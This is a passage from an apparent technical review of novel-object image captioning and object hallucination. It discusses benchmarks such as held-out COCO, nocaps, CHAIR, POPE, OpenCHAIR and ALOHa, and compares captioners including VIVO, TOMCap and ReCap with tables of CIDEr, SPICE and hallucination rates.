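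Earlier training may also have exposed the detector to images of the objects. YOLO networks are commonly pretrained on ImageNet, and Demirel and colleagues don't discuss whether theirs was. If it was, labelled images of zebras could have improved its features, even though the team removed zebras from the detection data.

### What should count as zero-shot?

In machine learning, "zero-shot" usually means handling a class without any training examples of it. Demirel and colleagues call the earlier methods "partial zero-shot" and treat their scores as upper bounds for true zero-shot captioning. They also have a practical reason for the distinction, since a supervised detector has a fixed list of classes and a captioner used on everyday photographs will encounter objects outside that list.

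Hendricks and colleagues wanted instead to combine what a system can learn from labelled images with what it can learn from text, without anyone writing captions for the new object. This is also a realistic situation. Anderson and colleagues note that Open Images has 1.9 million images with boxes for 600 object classes, while MSCOCO captions are based on only 91. Most of the 600 classes therefore have labelled pictures but no good captions.

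Anderson and colleagues also argue that any method for naming new objects needs some outside information, as zero-shot learning does generally. Demirel and colleagues' system gets it from word2vec vectors, which come from text that mentions zebras. A captioner with no source for the word "zebra" could at best describe "a striped animal like a horse", which would be a good caption but would have an F1 of 0. Held-out F1 can't measure how well a system handles something wholly new, because it gives credit only for using the object's name, which the system must have received from somewhere.

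The usual version of the split therefore tests whether a model can combine separate sources of knowledge. Demirel and colleagues' harder version tests whether word similarity can replace labelled pictures, so a score on one version shouldn't count as progress on the other.

### Why the split doesn't work for models trained on web captions

The split depends on the experimenter controlling every captioned picture used to train the model. Removing 12,589 photographs from MSCOCO does not make zebras new to a model that has already trained on captioned zebras from the web. Such a model may name zebras correctly because it can generalise or because it trained on thousands of captioned examples, and its score can't distinguish the two. Vo and colleagues make this objection to several captioners pretrained on large image-text collections, and call their results "doubly ambiguous".

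A proper test would require filtering the withheld objects out of the pretraining data and retraining every part of the model that learned from captioned images, including the image encoder. The filter would have to catch plurals, synonyms and names in other languages, and a strict version would also remove pictures that show an object their captions don't name. A second model, trained on an equally large set with random pairs removed, would show whether any drop in performance came from the missing objects or just from having less data.

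Small errors in the filter could matter at this scale. Suppose a collection has a billion image-text pairs and one in 10,000 mentions a zebra. A filter that catches 99% of those 100,000 pairs would still leave 1,000. A few leaks might be harmless, at least for older models. In tests by Venugopalan and colleagues, an ordinary captioner hardly ever used the rare words, which had appeared 52 times on average in its training captions. A thousand examples could have a much larger effect.

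A less demanding option is to filter only the last stage of training. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) did this in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*. They used a vision-language model in which a small network called an adapter converts a pretrained image encoder's vectors into a form that a pretrained language model can use. They removed concepts including zebra, pizza and microwave from the paired data used to train this connection. The resulting model failed to recognise those concepts, even though its image encoder and language model each had a representation of them.

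This closely resembles the Deep Compositional Captioner before its weights were copied, so newer and larger components don't remove the problem by themselves.

Gideoni and colleagues explain the failure with a condition on linear adapters. Let v be the image vector for a concept and w the corresponding text vector. Suppose that

v_zebra = v_horse + v_stripes

and that the adapter T has learned to convert horses and stripes correctly. Because T is linear, it converts the zebra vector to

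T(v_zebra) = w_horse + w_stripes.

If the image vector for "zebra" is the sum of the vectors for "horse" and "stripes", a linear adapter maps it to the sum of their mapped vectors. That is the right answer only if "zebra" is also "horse" plus "stripes" in the language model. More generally, a linear adapter can match every concept only if every such relation among the image vectors also holds among the text vectors.

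The team found that the two sets of relations often differ. They tested 15,455 analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", using both words and photographs. The correct answer was among the ten closest concepts more than 75% of the time for every text model, but less than 45% of the time for every image model. This is good evidence that images and text are organised differently, but it may exaggerate the difficulty for zebras. Many of the analogies involve countries and cities, which are much harder to represent in a photograph than animals or kitchen appliances.

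Filtering the held-out objects from the last training stage also doesn't remove what the model learned about them earlier. If the image encoder is CLIP, a model trained to match web images with their captions, it has already learned from captioned images of zebras. The experiment then tests whether the adapter can use that knowledge, not whether the whole model can caption an object that is new to it.

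Another way to avoid retraining is to choose test images according to what the pretraining data contain. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) searched each CLIP model's training collection and built a test set of combinations of objects that appeared in it individually but never together. How often the objects appeared individually predicted how well CLIP handled a new combination. This method takes far less computation than retraining, but it can't restore the original split, because a web collection large enough to train CLIP will almost certainly contain captioned pictures of all eight objects.

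## What happens with hundreds of unseen object classes?

Held-out COCO tests only eight objects, each closely related to an object in the training captions. Agrawal and colleagues built *nocaps* (for "novel object captioning at scale") to test 394 classes that MSCOCO captions rarely or never mention. When every object in a picture comes from those classes, an ordinary captioner's CIDEr score falls by more than half. Later captioners recovered most of that drop, usually because another part of the system supplied the objects' names.

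### The photographs and the rules

Nocaps contains 15,100 photographs from Open Images, 4,500 for validation and 10,600 for testing. The team left out pictures with only one class of object and kept every picture with more than six. They chose the remaining images by repeatedly drawing a few at random and keeping the one that made the mix of classes most even, so that people, cars and plants wouldn't dominate.

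Paid workers wrote 11 captions for each photograph, or 166,100 in total. Ten serve as references, and the eleventh, chosen at random, is scored against them to measure human performance. In a pilot study, one worker described a red panda as "a brown rodent". The team therefore showed workers a list of the object classes in each picture, but told them they didn't have to use every word.

The list made the captions more accurate, but it also means the human scores come from people who had help identifying the objects. Open Images class names probably appear more often in the references because of it, which would favour captioners that get their words from an Open Images detector.

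The team counts 119 classes as in-domain. These are the 80 MSCOCO categories and 39 others, such as "plate" and "tree", that the MSCOCO training captions mention more than 1,000 times. The remaining 394 classes are out-of-domain.

| Group | Classes in the image | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain | only in-domain classes | 1,311 |
| Near-domain | both kinds | 7,406 |
| Out-of-domain | only out-of-domain classes | 1,883 |

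An out-of-domain image in held-out COCO can show a zebra beside a person, but one in nocaps can't include any labelled object from the familiar classes. The new classes can still appear in MSCOCO. *VIVO* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2020) ran an Open Images detector on the MSCOCO training photographs and found no examples of 194 of the detector's 568 classes. Those 194 classes made up only 0.24% of the objects detected in the nocaps validation images. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from objects that appear in a few MSCOCO photographs and seldom or never in the captions.

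The rules permit human-written image-caption pairs only from MSCOCO. Captioners may also learn from 1.7 million Open Images photographs with bounding boxes for 600 classes, and from outside text, knowledge bases and other detection datasets. They may not use the correct object labels for the test images. A separate leaderboard, nocaps (XD), accepts systems trained on any extra data.

### What eight hand-picked objects could not test

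The new classes vary much more in how closely they resemble familiar ones. A tiger looks something like a cat, but Agrawal and colleagues found that jellyfish, beetles and cellos differ greatly from the in-domain classes, both in appearance and in how people use their names. A method that borrows the sentence patterns of a similar word has few close matches to choose from for such classes.

Nocaps also tests whether a captioner can choose what to mention. Its images contain four object classes on average, and almost 22% contain more than six. A detector with hundreds of labels can return several for one picture, including overlapping ones such as "dog" and "mammal". The photographs also come from a different collection, so even familiar objects may appear in unfamiliar settings.

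Held-out COCO still has one advantage over nocaps, in that researchers can restore the withheld captions and measure how well the same captioner does when trained on them. Nocaps has no training captions for its new classes, so researchers have to use the human score as the target.

### The first baselines

The table gives CIDEr scores on the validation images. The forced words are the names of detected objects, which constrained beam search puts into the caption. ELMo is the pretrained language model that helps the captioner use these words.

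| Captioner | In-domain | Near-domain | Out-of-domain | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Down | 78.1 | 57.7 | 31.3 | 55.3 |
| Up-Down, ELMo, forced words | 79.3 | 73.8 | 71.7 | 74.3 |
| The same, with correct labels | 84.2 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 83.3 |
| Neural Baby Talk | 62.7 | 51.9 | 54.0 | 53.9 |
| Neural Baby Talk, forced words | 62.3 | 61.2 | 63.7 | 61.9 |
| People | 84.4 | 85.0 | 95.7 | 87.1 |

Up-Down, trained only on MSCOCO captions, scores 78.1 on in-domain images and 31.3 on out-of-domain ones. The human score rises from 84.4 to 95.7, so the drop can't be due to people disagreeing more about the unfamiliar pictures. Up-Down falls from 93% of the human score to 33%. It described a dolphin's fin above the water as "A bird on the ocean in the ocean."

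A stronger captioner improves results only slightly if it has no new source of object names. *RORPCap* (2025) lists M2, a later transformer captioner, at 85.7 on in-domain images and 38.9 on out-of-domain ones.

Correct labels raise Up-Down's score on out-of-domain images to 86.7, 15 points above its score with detected labels. It still trails the human writers, who also had a list of the objects. The gap is wider on SPICE, which compares objects, attributes and relations, where Up-Down scores 10.6 and the human writers score 14.0. Correct labels therefore solve only part of the problem, because the captioner also has to describe what the objects look like and how they relate to each other.

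### VIVO: learning names before captions

VIVO ("visual vocabulary"), by Hu and colleagues, first trains a transformer to match image regions with object names, rather than forcing names into finished captions. This training uses photographs that have tags but no captions. The tags cover 6,400 classes from Open Images, many more than the 500 or so that the team's detector can label.

In each training step, the system hides some of an image's tags and has the transformer predict them from the image regions and the remaining tags. For a picture of a person playing an accordion, it might hide "accordion" and leave "person", so the transformer has to learn which visual features go with "accordion".

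Tags have no natural order, so if the system hides "dog" and "cat", either word could belong in either gap. VIVO therefore compares the predictions with the hidden tags as a set. If pᵢ(t) is the probability of tag t in gap i, it assigns one tag α(i) to each gap so as to minimise

Σᵢ [1 − pᵢ(α(i))],

and then trains on the loss −Σᵢ log pᵢ(α(i)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the transformer predicts "dog" with probability 0.3 and "cat" with 0.6 at the first gap, and "dog" with 0.5 and "cat" with 0.2 at the second. The loss for each tag is one minus its probability, so assigning "dog" to the first gap and "cat" to the second gives a total of 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5. The reverse gives 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. VIVO uses the assignment with the lower total, so it doesn't penalise the transformer for predicting the tags in a different order.

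The second stage trains the same transformer on MSCOCO captions, with image regions and object tags as input. The transformer can learn the pattern "a person holding a ..." from familiar objects, then use it with "accordion" at test time. A detector still supplies tags for the test image, but the transformer has already learned to connect the tag words with image regions.

Hu and colleagues compare VIVO with Oscar, a transformer captioner of the same size that also receives object tags.

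| Captioner | CIDEr, out-of-domain | CIDEr, all | SPICE, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscar | 45.3 | 63.8 | 11.2 |
| Oscar, forced words | 75.3 | 79.3 | 11.9 |
| VIVO | 71.1 | 81.5 | 12.2 |
| VIVO, forced words | 83.0 | 85.3 | 12.2 |
| VIVO, forced words, trained on CIDEr | 87.5 | 88.3 | 12.4 |
| People | 95.7 | 87.1 | 14.2 |

Without forced words, tag training raised out-of-domain CIDEr by almost 26 points over Oscar. The F1 score for mentioning out-of-domain objects rose from 15.7% to 30.6%. Forced words then added 30 points for Oscar but only 12 for VIVO, presumably because VIVO was already using more of the object names.

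To isolate the effect of the tags, the team ran a smaller experiment with a tenth of the Open Images photographs. The overall CIDEr was 69.6 without tag training, 76.5 with tags from 500 classes, and 77.8 with tags from 6,400. The first 500 classes provided most of the benefit. Without the set-based matching, the 6,400-class score fell to 75.8.

The captions changed in ways these numbers don't measure. The captioner described a cello in a glass case as "a small orange vase with a handle on a table" without tag training, but named both the cello and the case after it.

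### Does passing the human score mean describing as well as people?

VIVO's best version had a CIDEr score of 88.3 across the validation images, compared with 87.1 for people. On the test images it scored 86.6, compared with 85.3. Hu and colleagues accurately report that it surpassed the human CIDEr score, but this doesn't mean its captions were as good as those people wrote.

VIVO scored well below people on out-of-domain test images, the ones nocaps was mainly designed to test, with 80.1 against 91.6. The overall score does not show this gap because those images make up only 18% of the test set, while 70% are near-domain, where VIVO was ahead by about three points. People also led on SPICE in every group.

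CIDEr rewards common wording, which also helps the captioner here, as it did on MSCOCO. VIVO scored 85.3, still below people, before the team trained it directly on CIDEr.

Human judgements give stronger evidence. In *Paraphrasing Is All You Need for Novel Object Captioning*, Yang, Tsai and colleagues (2022) asked 24 people to judge captions for 60 nocaps images. One of the systems judged was VinVL, a successor to Oscar, with VIVO's tag training added. It scored 91.4 CIDEr on the validation images, above the 87.1 for human captions.

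| Captions from | Judged to be human-written | Correctness, detail and fluency, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| VinVL with VIVO | 25% | 3.99, 3.70, 3.46 |
| Paraphrasing-to-Captioning | 43% | 4.06, 4.33, 4.24 |
| People | 53% | 4.09, 4.44, 4.18 |

The paper's text and table list the three ratings in different orders, but human captions scored higher than VinVL's on all three. Judges also thought twice as many of the human captions as VinVL captions were written by people. So a model can score higher than people on CIDEr even though readers find its captions clearly worse.

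### Learning from paraphrases

The middle row of that table shows Yang and colleagues' own method, Paraphrasing-to-Captioning. It starts with VIVO's tag training, then improves captions for Open Images photographs that have no human captions. It uses the language model BERT to generate possible improvements to the wording and CLIP to check how well they match the image.

In the first stage, the captioner describes an uncaptioned photograph and the system hides some words other than nouns. BERT fills the gaps, and CLIP scores the old and new captions against the photograph. The captioner learns from a replacement word w according to

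loss = −g log s(w), where g = max(0, tanh(A_new − A_old − α)).

Here s(w) is the captioner's probability for the word, A_new and A_old are the CLIP scores, and α is the margin by which A_new must exceed A_old. If it doesn't, g is 0 and the suggestion has no effect on the captioner's training. This check is essential because BERT doesn't take the photograph as input. Without it, overall CIDEr fell from 96.3 to 21.3.

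The second stage is self-critical training. For MSCOCO images, the reward is CIDEr plus the CLIP score. Uncaptioned images have no references for CIDEr, so their reward is the CLIP score plus a reward for avoiding repetition. Without the repetition reward, the captioner learned to raise its CLIP score by repeating an object, and described soda "on a counter with cans of cans".

Adding the parts one at a time shows where the improvement came from:

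| Training | CIDEr, out-of-domain | CIDEr, all | SPICE, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO captions after tag training | 68.8 | 81.2 | 12.3 |
| + BERT paraphrases | 73.2 | 84.2 | 12.7 |
| + CIDEr reward | 83.2 | 93.8 | 13.2 |
| + CLIP reward | 81.9 | 89.1 | 13.9 |
| + repetition penalty | 86.3 | 96.3 | 14.1 |

The largest CIDEr gain came from the ordinary CIDEr reward on MSCOCO images. The CLIP reward and the repetition penalty together added only 2.5 points of overall CIDEr, but they accounted for about half of the improvement in SPICE. They seem to have improved the content of the captions more than their agreement with common wording.

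In its main comparison, the paper reports a score of 95.4 on out-of-domain validation images, almost equal to the human score of 95.7. The table above gives 86.3 for the same group, probably because those tests didn't force words into the captions. On out-of-domain test images, the method scored 82.5, nine points below the human score. The method still depends on detected tags, and in one failure it called a raccoon a squirrel because the detector had made that mistake.

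Vo and colleagues report a score of 100.7 for NOC-REK on out-of-domain validation images, which is above the human score. But NOC-REK was also trained on CIDEr, so its score should be read with the same caution.

### More captions from the web

By 2021, researchers were also training captioners on image-text pairs from the web, which the XD leaderboard allows. One of these captioners, LEMON, improved with more data at the same model size. Its overall CIDEr on the validation images was 91.6 with 3 million pairs, 100.4 with 12 million and 106.8 with 200 million, according to Yang and colleagues. Their own method reached 104.1 with the 3-million-pair collection, so a better training method could make up for much of the difference in data.

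Those scores come from small versions of models that are at least four years old, so they don't indicate how well the strongest models of 2026 would do. Web captions may also have named many of the nocaps objects.

CIDEr may also be the wrong score for newer models. In *Adjudicated Captioning*, Tran Thanh, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general-purpose vision-language model from 2025, on the MSCOCO Karpathy test set. Even with similar captions as examples in its prompt, it had a CIDEr of only 77.1, far below captioners trained to imitate MSCOCO. Yet its SPICE of 23.3 was the highest in their comparison. It apparently got much of the content right but worded it differently from the reference captions.

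### Captioners trained on text alone

Some recent captioners train on captions without photographs. They rely on CLIP, whose separate image and text encoders give matching images and texts similar vectors. During training, a decoder learns to reconstruct each caption from its text vector. At test time, the decoder receives an image vector instead.

The substitution doesn't work perfectly, because image vectors and text vectors tend to occupy different regions of the shared space. Earlier systems added random noise to the text vectors so that the decoder would tolerate the difference. Fonseca, Martins and Rocha (2025), in *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction*, first correct each number e in a text vector:

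e′ = (e − μ_text) × σ_image / σ_text + μ_image

The means μ and standard deviations σ come from separate collections of images and captions, so the correction needs no matched pairs. Suppose that one dimension has a hypothetical mean of 0.2 and standard deviation of 0.1 for text, and −0.1 and 0.05 for images. A text value of 0.3, one standard deviation above the text mean, becomes −0.05, one standard deviation above the image mean. On MSCOCO, this correction raised CIDEr from 79.3 to 103.4.

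Their captioner, TOMCap, uses SigLIP2, a newer encoder of the same kind as CLIP. For each image it also retrieves four similar captions from a store of 16 million and gives them to its decoder, the language model GPT-2. Most of the stored captions come from two web collections, so they can supply names that MSCOCO captions lack. TOMCap's larger version scored 75.9 on out-of-domain validation images. The team didn't report test scores because the nocaps online benchmark was unavailable.

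Tran Thanh and colleagues improved an existing text-only captioner, IFCap, without retraining it. Their system retrieves nine MSCOCO captions with a larger CLIP encoder, and a second image-text model keeps the best five. IFCap then writes 20 candidate captions, and two small networks choose among them. This raised IFCap's out-of-domain score from 72.1 to 78.0. For nocaps, the team trained the two small networks on the benchmark's validation images, but not their reference captions, so the system had some chance to adapt to the test.

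### Captioners trained on synthetic images

Another approach is to generate a picture for each caption with a model such as Stable Diffusion, then train on the resulting pairs. The captions are usually well written, but the pictures often leave out objects or give them the wrong attributes. *SynC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore matches each caption to a better picture from the whole generated set. It finds several candidate pictures for a caption, uses each one to retrieve captions, and keeps the picture whose retrieved captions are closest to the original.

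*Entity-Faithful Repair of Synthetic Supervision for Zero-Shot Image Captioning* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the picture and repairs the caption instead. A detector checks which objects in the caption appear in the picture. A language model then rewrites the caption using those objects and one similar caption from the collection. The method keeps whichever version, new or original, CLIP scores as the better match to the picture. Training gives less weight to pairs that still look unreliable.

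Their captioner, ReCap, scored 43.3 on out-of-domain images, well below the retrieval-based systems, but it uses no retrieved captions or detected objects at test time. Liu and colleagues argue that retrieval can bring in information about the test domain, which makes it hard to tell how much the captioner itself has learned to generalise. ReCap's synthetic pictures illustrate MSCOCO captions, so few are likely to show a cello or a jellyfish.

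The table compares these systems with three earlier text-only captioners. All the scores are CIDEr on the nocaps validation images.

| Captioner | Help at test time | In-domain | Out-of-domain | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapDec (2022) | none | 60.1 | 28.7 | 45.9 |
| ReCap (2026) | none | 68.4 | 43.3 | 58.9 |
| ViECap (2023) | object names | 61.1 | 65.0 | 66.2 |
| IFCap (2024) | retrieved captions, object names | 70.1 | 72.1 | 74.0 |
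| TOMCap, large (2025) | retrieved captions | 77.1 | 75.9 | 76.4 |
| Adjudicated Captioning (2026) | as IFCap, plus image-text scorers | 75.5 | 78.0 | 79.7 |
| People | list of objects | 84.4 | 95.7 | 87.1 |

Some overall CIDEr scores are higher than the score for any single group. CIDEr's phrase weights depend on which captions are being scored, so the overall score isn't an average of the group scores.

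### What CLIP has already learned

All the captioners in that table are "zero-shot" only in the sense that nobody trained the captioner itself on human-captioned photographs. The original CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs, and the larger encoder in *Adjudicated Captioning* learned from about two billion. Tran Thanh and colleagues acknowledge that every existing method, including theirs, uses paired data somewhere in the system. Their second image-text model had even been trained on captioned MSCOCO photographs.

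Paraphrasing-to-Captioning has the same dependence. Its captioner needs no captions of the new objects, but CLIP evaluates every caption it learns from. When Yang and colleagues replaced CLIP with SR-PL, another image-text matching model, overall CIDEr fell from 96.3 to 84.6.

Even so, a captioner may not name an object that its encoder can recognise. CapDec combines a CLIP encoder with GPT-2, a language model trained on a large amount of web text. Both parts had probably encountered accordions and jellyfish, yet CapDec's out-of-domain score was 28.7, slightly below the 31.3 of Up-Down, which used neither CLIP nor GPT-2. ViECap, which also uses CLIP and GPT-2 but puts likely object names into the decoder's prompt, scored 65.0. CapDec and ViECap differ in other ways, but a gap that large suggests that the main difficulty is still getting from a recognised object to the right word in the sentence,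 the problem seen in the zebra captions in 2015.

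## Do large pretrained models still hallucinate outside familiar data?

*Plausible May Not Be Faithful* measured how often captioners pretrained on millions of image-text pairs name something that isn't in the image, which CIDEr scores on nocaps don't show. These captioners still hallucinated more on nocaps than on MSCOCO, although the rise was small for the best of them. Tests of newer and larger models mostly measure instead how easily expectations about a scene mislead the model.

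### Hallucination on MSCOCO and nocaps

CHAIR's list of 80 MSCOCO categories covers too few objects for nocaps, so the team built a longer list from the 600 Open Images classes, which form a hierarchy. They kept the classes that have subclasses or stand alone and counted each remaining class as the broader one above it, which gave 139 categories.

All the captioners in the table were last trained on MSCOCO captions. BLIP and OFA are image-text models from 2022. The nocaps figures cover out-of-domain validation images.

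| Captioner | Pretraining pairs | Trained on CIDEr | CHAIRs, MSCOCO | CHAIRs, nocaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinVL Base | 6.5 million | no | 10.0 | 21.2 |
| VinVL Base | 6.5 million | yes | 10.9 | 32.1 |
| BLIP Large | 129 million | no | 8.8 | 10.5 |
| OFA Large | 21 million | no | 8.9 | 10.2 |
| OFA Large | 21 million | yes | 8.1 | 12.4 |

Without CIDEr training, VinVL's hallucination rate more than doubled on nocaps, while BLIP's and OFA's rose by less than a fifth. More pretraining data probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because OFA did as well as BLIP with a sixth of the image-text pairs (plus some unpaired data). VinVL also differs from both in taking its image features from an object detector.

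Training on CIDEr did far more harm on unfamiliar images. It raised VinVL's hallucination rate by 0.9 points on MSCOCO and 10.9 points on nocaps. It lowered OFA's rate on MSCOCO but raised it on nocaps, so testing only on MSCOCO would have suggested that the captions had become more truthful. After CIDEr training, OFA described a mirror on top of a chest of drawers that had none.

The two columns use different photographs and category lists, so the gap between them doesn't measure unfamiliarity alone. The broad nocaps categories can also hide substitutions like the captions that called zebras giraffes, because a caption that names the wrong animal counts as correct if both animals belong to the same category.

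### Captions mattered more than image features

To find out what reduces hallucination, the team built captioners that differed in one part at a time. They first paired each of several image encoders with the same decoder, a version of BERT that generates text from left to right, and trained it on MSCOCO captions.

| Image encoder | CHAIRs, MSCOCO | CHAIRs, nocaps |
|---|---|---|
| Detector regions (ResNeXt-152) | 12.9 | 41.1 |
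| CLIP, grid features (RN50×64) | 13.2 | 36.6 |
| CLIP, 32-pixel patches (ViT-B/32) | 17.9 | 46.8 |
| CLIP, 16-pixel patches (ViT-B/16) | 14.7 | 42.3 |
| CLIP, 14-pixel patches, larger model (ViT-L/14) | 11.6 | 33.5 |

Smaller patches reduced hallucination even when the encoder stayed about the same size. Detector regions did slightly better than the grid features on MSCOCO but worse on nocaps. The team points out that a detector passes on only the objects it has found, so when it makes mistakes on unfamiliar pictures, the decoder has little other information to use.

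Even with the best encoder, a third of the nocaps captions named an absent object. TopDown would have reached a similar rate, 33%, on pictures of withheld objects if those pictures had caused the whole rise in hallucination on the Novel Object split. The match is partly luck, because the captioners, photographs and category lists all differ, but the nocaps result shows that such a rate is possible.

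The team then gave the captioner with the best encoder extra pretraining on CC3M and Visual Genome before training it on the MSCOCO captions. CC3M is a collection of three million image-text pairs, and Visual Genome has many short descriptions of parts of each picture.

| Extra pretraining | CHAIRs, MSCOCO | CHAIRs, nocaps | CIDEr, nocaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11.6 | 33.5 | 59.8 |
| matching images to texts, CC3M | 11.7 | 33.8 | 59.9 |
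| writing captions, Visual Genome | 9.8 | 13.9 | 62.8 |
| writing captions, CC3M | 10.9 | 14.5 | 92.1 |
| writing captions and filling in hidden object names, CC3M | 9.0 | 13.1 | 94.0 |

Training the model to write captions more than halved its hallucination rate on nocaps, whereas image-text matching made no difference. The MSCOCO rate fell much less. We would expect this if the captioner hallucinated on nocaps mainly because it had never been trained to describe the objects there, even though the CLIP encoder had probably encountered most of them.

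Visual Genome lowered hallucination about as much as CC3M but barely raised CIDEr. Part of the reason is that the captioner named 0.24 fewer objects per nocaps caption. Its description of a printer changed from "A pair of scissors sitting on top of a piece of paper" to "A large black machine", which is true but vague.

The method in the last row hides all the object names in a training caption and has the model fill them in. It cut the hallucination rate on MSCOCO by 17.4%, compared with 1.7% for hiding words at random. But the team took the hidden names from the same category lists that CHAIR uses for scoring, so the benefit may be smaller for other objects.

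### POPE: asking about absent objects

From 2023, researchers connected image encoders to large language models to build models that could converse about a picture. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested five of these and found that their CHAIR scores depended heavily on the prompt. LLaVA, an early open model, had a CHAIRs of 32.7% when asked for a short caption and 62.7% when asked for a brief description. Its descriptions were about 40% longer than its captions.

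They therefore replaced captions with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Their test, POPE, asks six questions about each of 500 MSCOCO images, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. It chooses the absent objects in one of three ways:

- The random condition draws them from all the absent objects.
- The popular condition uses the objects that are most common in the whole dataset.
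- The adversarial condition uses the objects that most often appear with those in the picture.

For an image of a dinner table, the question might be about a surfboard in the random condition, a car in the popular condition and a fork in the adversarial condition.

In the adversarial condition, InstructBLIP answered "yes" for 44.6% of absent objects. This figure is derived from two that the paper reports, the share of "yes" answers (Y) and the share of present objects that the model recognised (R). Because half the objects are present, the share of absent objects that received a "yes" is 2Y − R, which here is 2 × 68.97 − 93.33 = 44.6%.

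| Model | "Yes" to absent objects, random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 16.5% | 31.2% | 44.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 27.0% | 45.8% | 50.1% |
| LLaVA | 90.9% | 94.9% | 98.3% |

LLaVA answered "yes" to almost every question, so its results show little about how the scene affected its answers. InstructBLIP's results are more informative. It recognised 93% to 94% of the present objects in all three conditions, but its false "yes" rate nearly tripled in the adversarial condition, where the absent objects fitted the scene. This condition doesn't isolate the effect of co-occurrence, though, because very common objects tend to appear with almost everything.

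The same preference appears in free descriptions. For four of the models, between 42% and 55% of the hallucinated objects in an average image were among the ten most common MSCOCO categories. These models are now far out of date, but their errors tended towards familiar objects, so a question about a rare absent object would probably have been easy for them.

### Why a fixed list of objects fails

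POPE avoids long captions, but people still want to know whether they are accurate. CHAIR misses most of the possible errors in them. *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations* (Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a caption that mentions a guitar that isn't in the picture, which CHAIR ignores because guitars aren't on its list of objects. CHAIR also treats "goose" and "duck" as the same object because both count as birds.

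A fixed list of objects can also make a method for reducing hallucination look more effective than it is. TLC-A, an earlier method that targets the 80 listed categories, lowered BLIP-2's CHAIRi from 1.7% to 1.3%. But on OpenCHAIR, Ben-Kish and colleagues' benchmark of about 2,400 kinds of object, BLIP-2 scored 17.0% both with and without TLC-A.

To build OpenCHAIR, the team used a language model to write roughly 5,000 captions that mention varied objects, and an image generator to illustrate them. They checked the results by hand and removed 3%. To score a captioner, the system extracts the concrete objects from its caption and asks a language model whether a picture with the original caption would contain each one. The score is the share of objects for which the answer is "no".

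BLIP-2's 17.0% is ten times its CHAIRi on MSCOCO, but unfamiliar objects don't account for all of the difference. The pictures are also synthetic, the matching is stricter, and the original caption may leave out visible things. Wrongly rejecting 5% of correct mentions would alone add about four points. When people checked more than 400 decisions, however, OpenCHAIR had a balanced accuracy of 93% to 95%, compared with 77% to 90% for CHAIR. *AdaIAT* (2026) uses a version that also lets the language model answer "uncertain" and leaves those objects out of the rate.

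### ALOHa and partial credit

*ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) kept real photographs and human references but removed the fixed list of objects. A language model extracts the visible objects from the generated caption and the references, and a detector adds any others it finds. The system then pairs each object in the caption with a reference object to maximize the total similarity of their text vectors. Each caption object's score is its similarity to its paired object, and the caption's score is the lowest of these.

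Suppose a caption mentions a giraffe, a field and a bench, and the references mention a zebra, a field and grass. With invented numbers, the pairs might score 0.7 for giraffe and zebra, 1.0 for field and field, and 0.2 for bench and grass. The caption's score is then the lowest of these, 0.2, and the bench is the most likely hallucination.

The team tested the measure on captions with one object swapped for a similar one. The table shows how often each measure identified the swapped-in object.

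| Captions with one object swapped | CHAIR | ALOHa |
|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO | 79.0% | 40.0% |
| nocaps, all images | 14.4% | 45.2% |
| nocaps, out-of-domain images | 12.2% | 48.8% |

CHAIR is much better on the objects it was made for and nearly useless on the rest. ALOHa works about equally well on both but still misses the error more than half the time.

ALOHa's partial credit would be a problem on the Novel Object split. Petryk and colleagues intend the metric to penalize "wolf" less than "potato" when the picture shows a dog. By the same rule, calling a zebra a "giraffe" is a mild error, although it is the main error that the split produces. ALOHa also needs good reference captions, and its results can change when the company behind its language model updates the model. *OVFact* (Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues, 2025) needs no references because it checks long captions against the image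 with visual tools.

### How often do newer models hallucinate?

*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared several generations of open models on Object HalBench, which counts hallucinated objects in generated descriptions. LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 2023, named an absent object in 46.7% of its descriptions. Its successor LLaVA-NeXT-7B did so in 17.7%, and Qwen2-VL-7B, from 2024, in 15.7%. A version of Qwen2-VL with ten times as many parameters scored almost the same, at 15.4%.

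The team also tested whether models would detect a missing object in pictures from their training data. They covered one object in each of 500 MSCOCO training images with a black patch, then asked the models whether the object was there.

| Model | "Yes" to the covered object |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 33.8% |
| InternVL2-8B | 35.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 5.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 22.2% |
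| Qwen2-VL-72B | 35.8% |

The largest Qwen2-VL model did worst of the three. "Yes" can be a reasonable answer here, because a black patch next to a keyboard suggests that something is underneath, and a larger model may be better at guessing what. Li and colleagues also report that models hallucinate more on images they trained on. Familiar photographs can therefore cause errors when a model answers from what it has learned instead of what is visible.

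Much of the problem seems to arise late in the model. Simple classifiers trained on its internal states correctly judged whether the object was visible about 95% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 81% of the time. The classifiers had an advantage because they were trained for exactly this task. Still, the gap resembles the one in the 2015 captioners, which could detect a zebra without writing the word.

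Retraining only the output layer, about 2% of the parameters, cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's false "yes" rate from 51.0% to 15.8% and its hallucinated descriptions from 46.7% to 34.7%. Qwen2-VL-72B's false "yes" rate also fell sharply, but its hallucinated descriptions fell only from 15.4% to 15.2%, so better answers to yes-or-no questions don't guarantee better captions.

### Expected and unexpected objects

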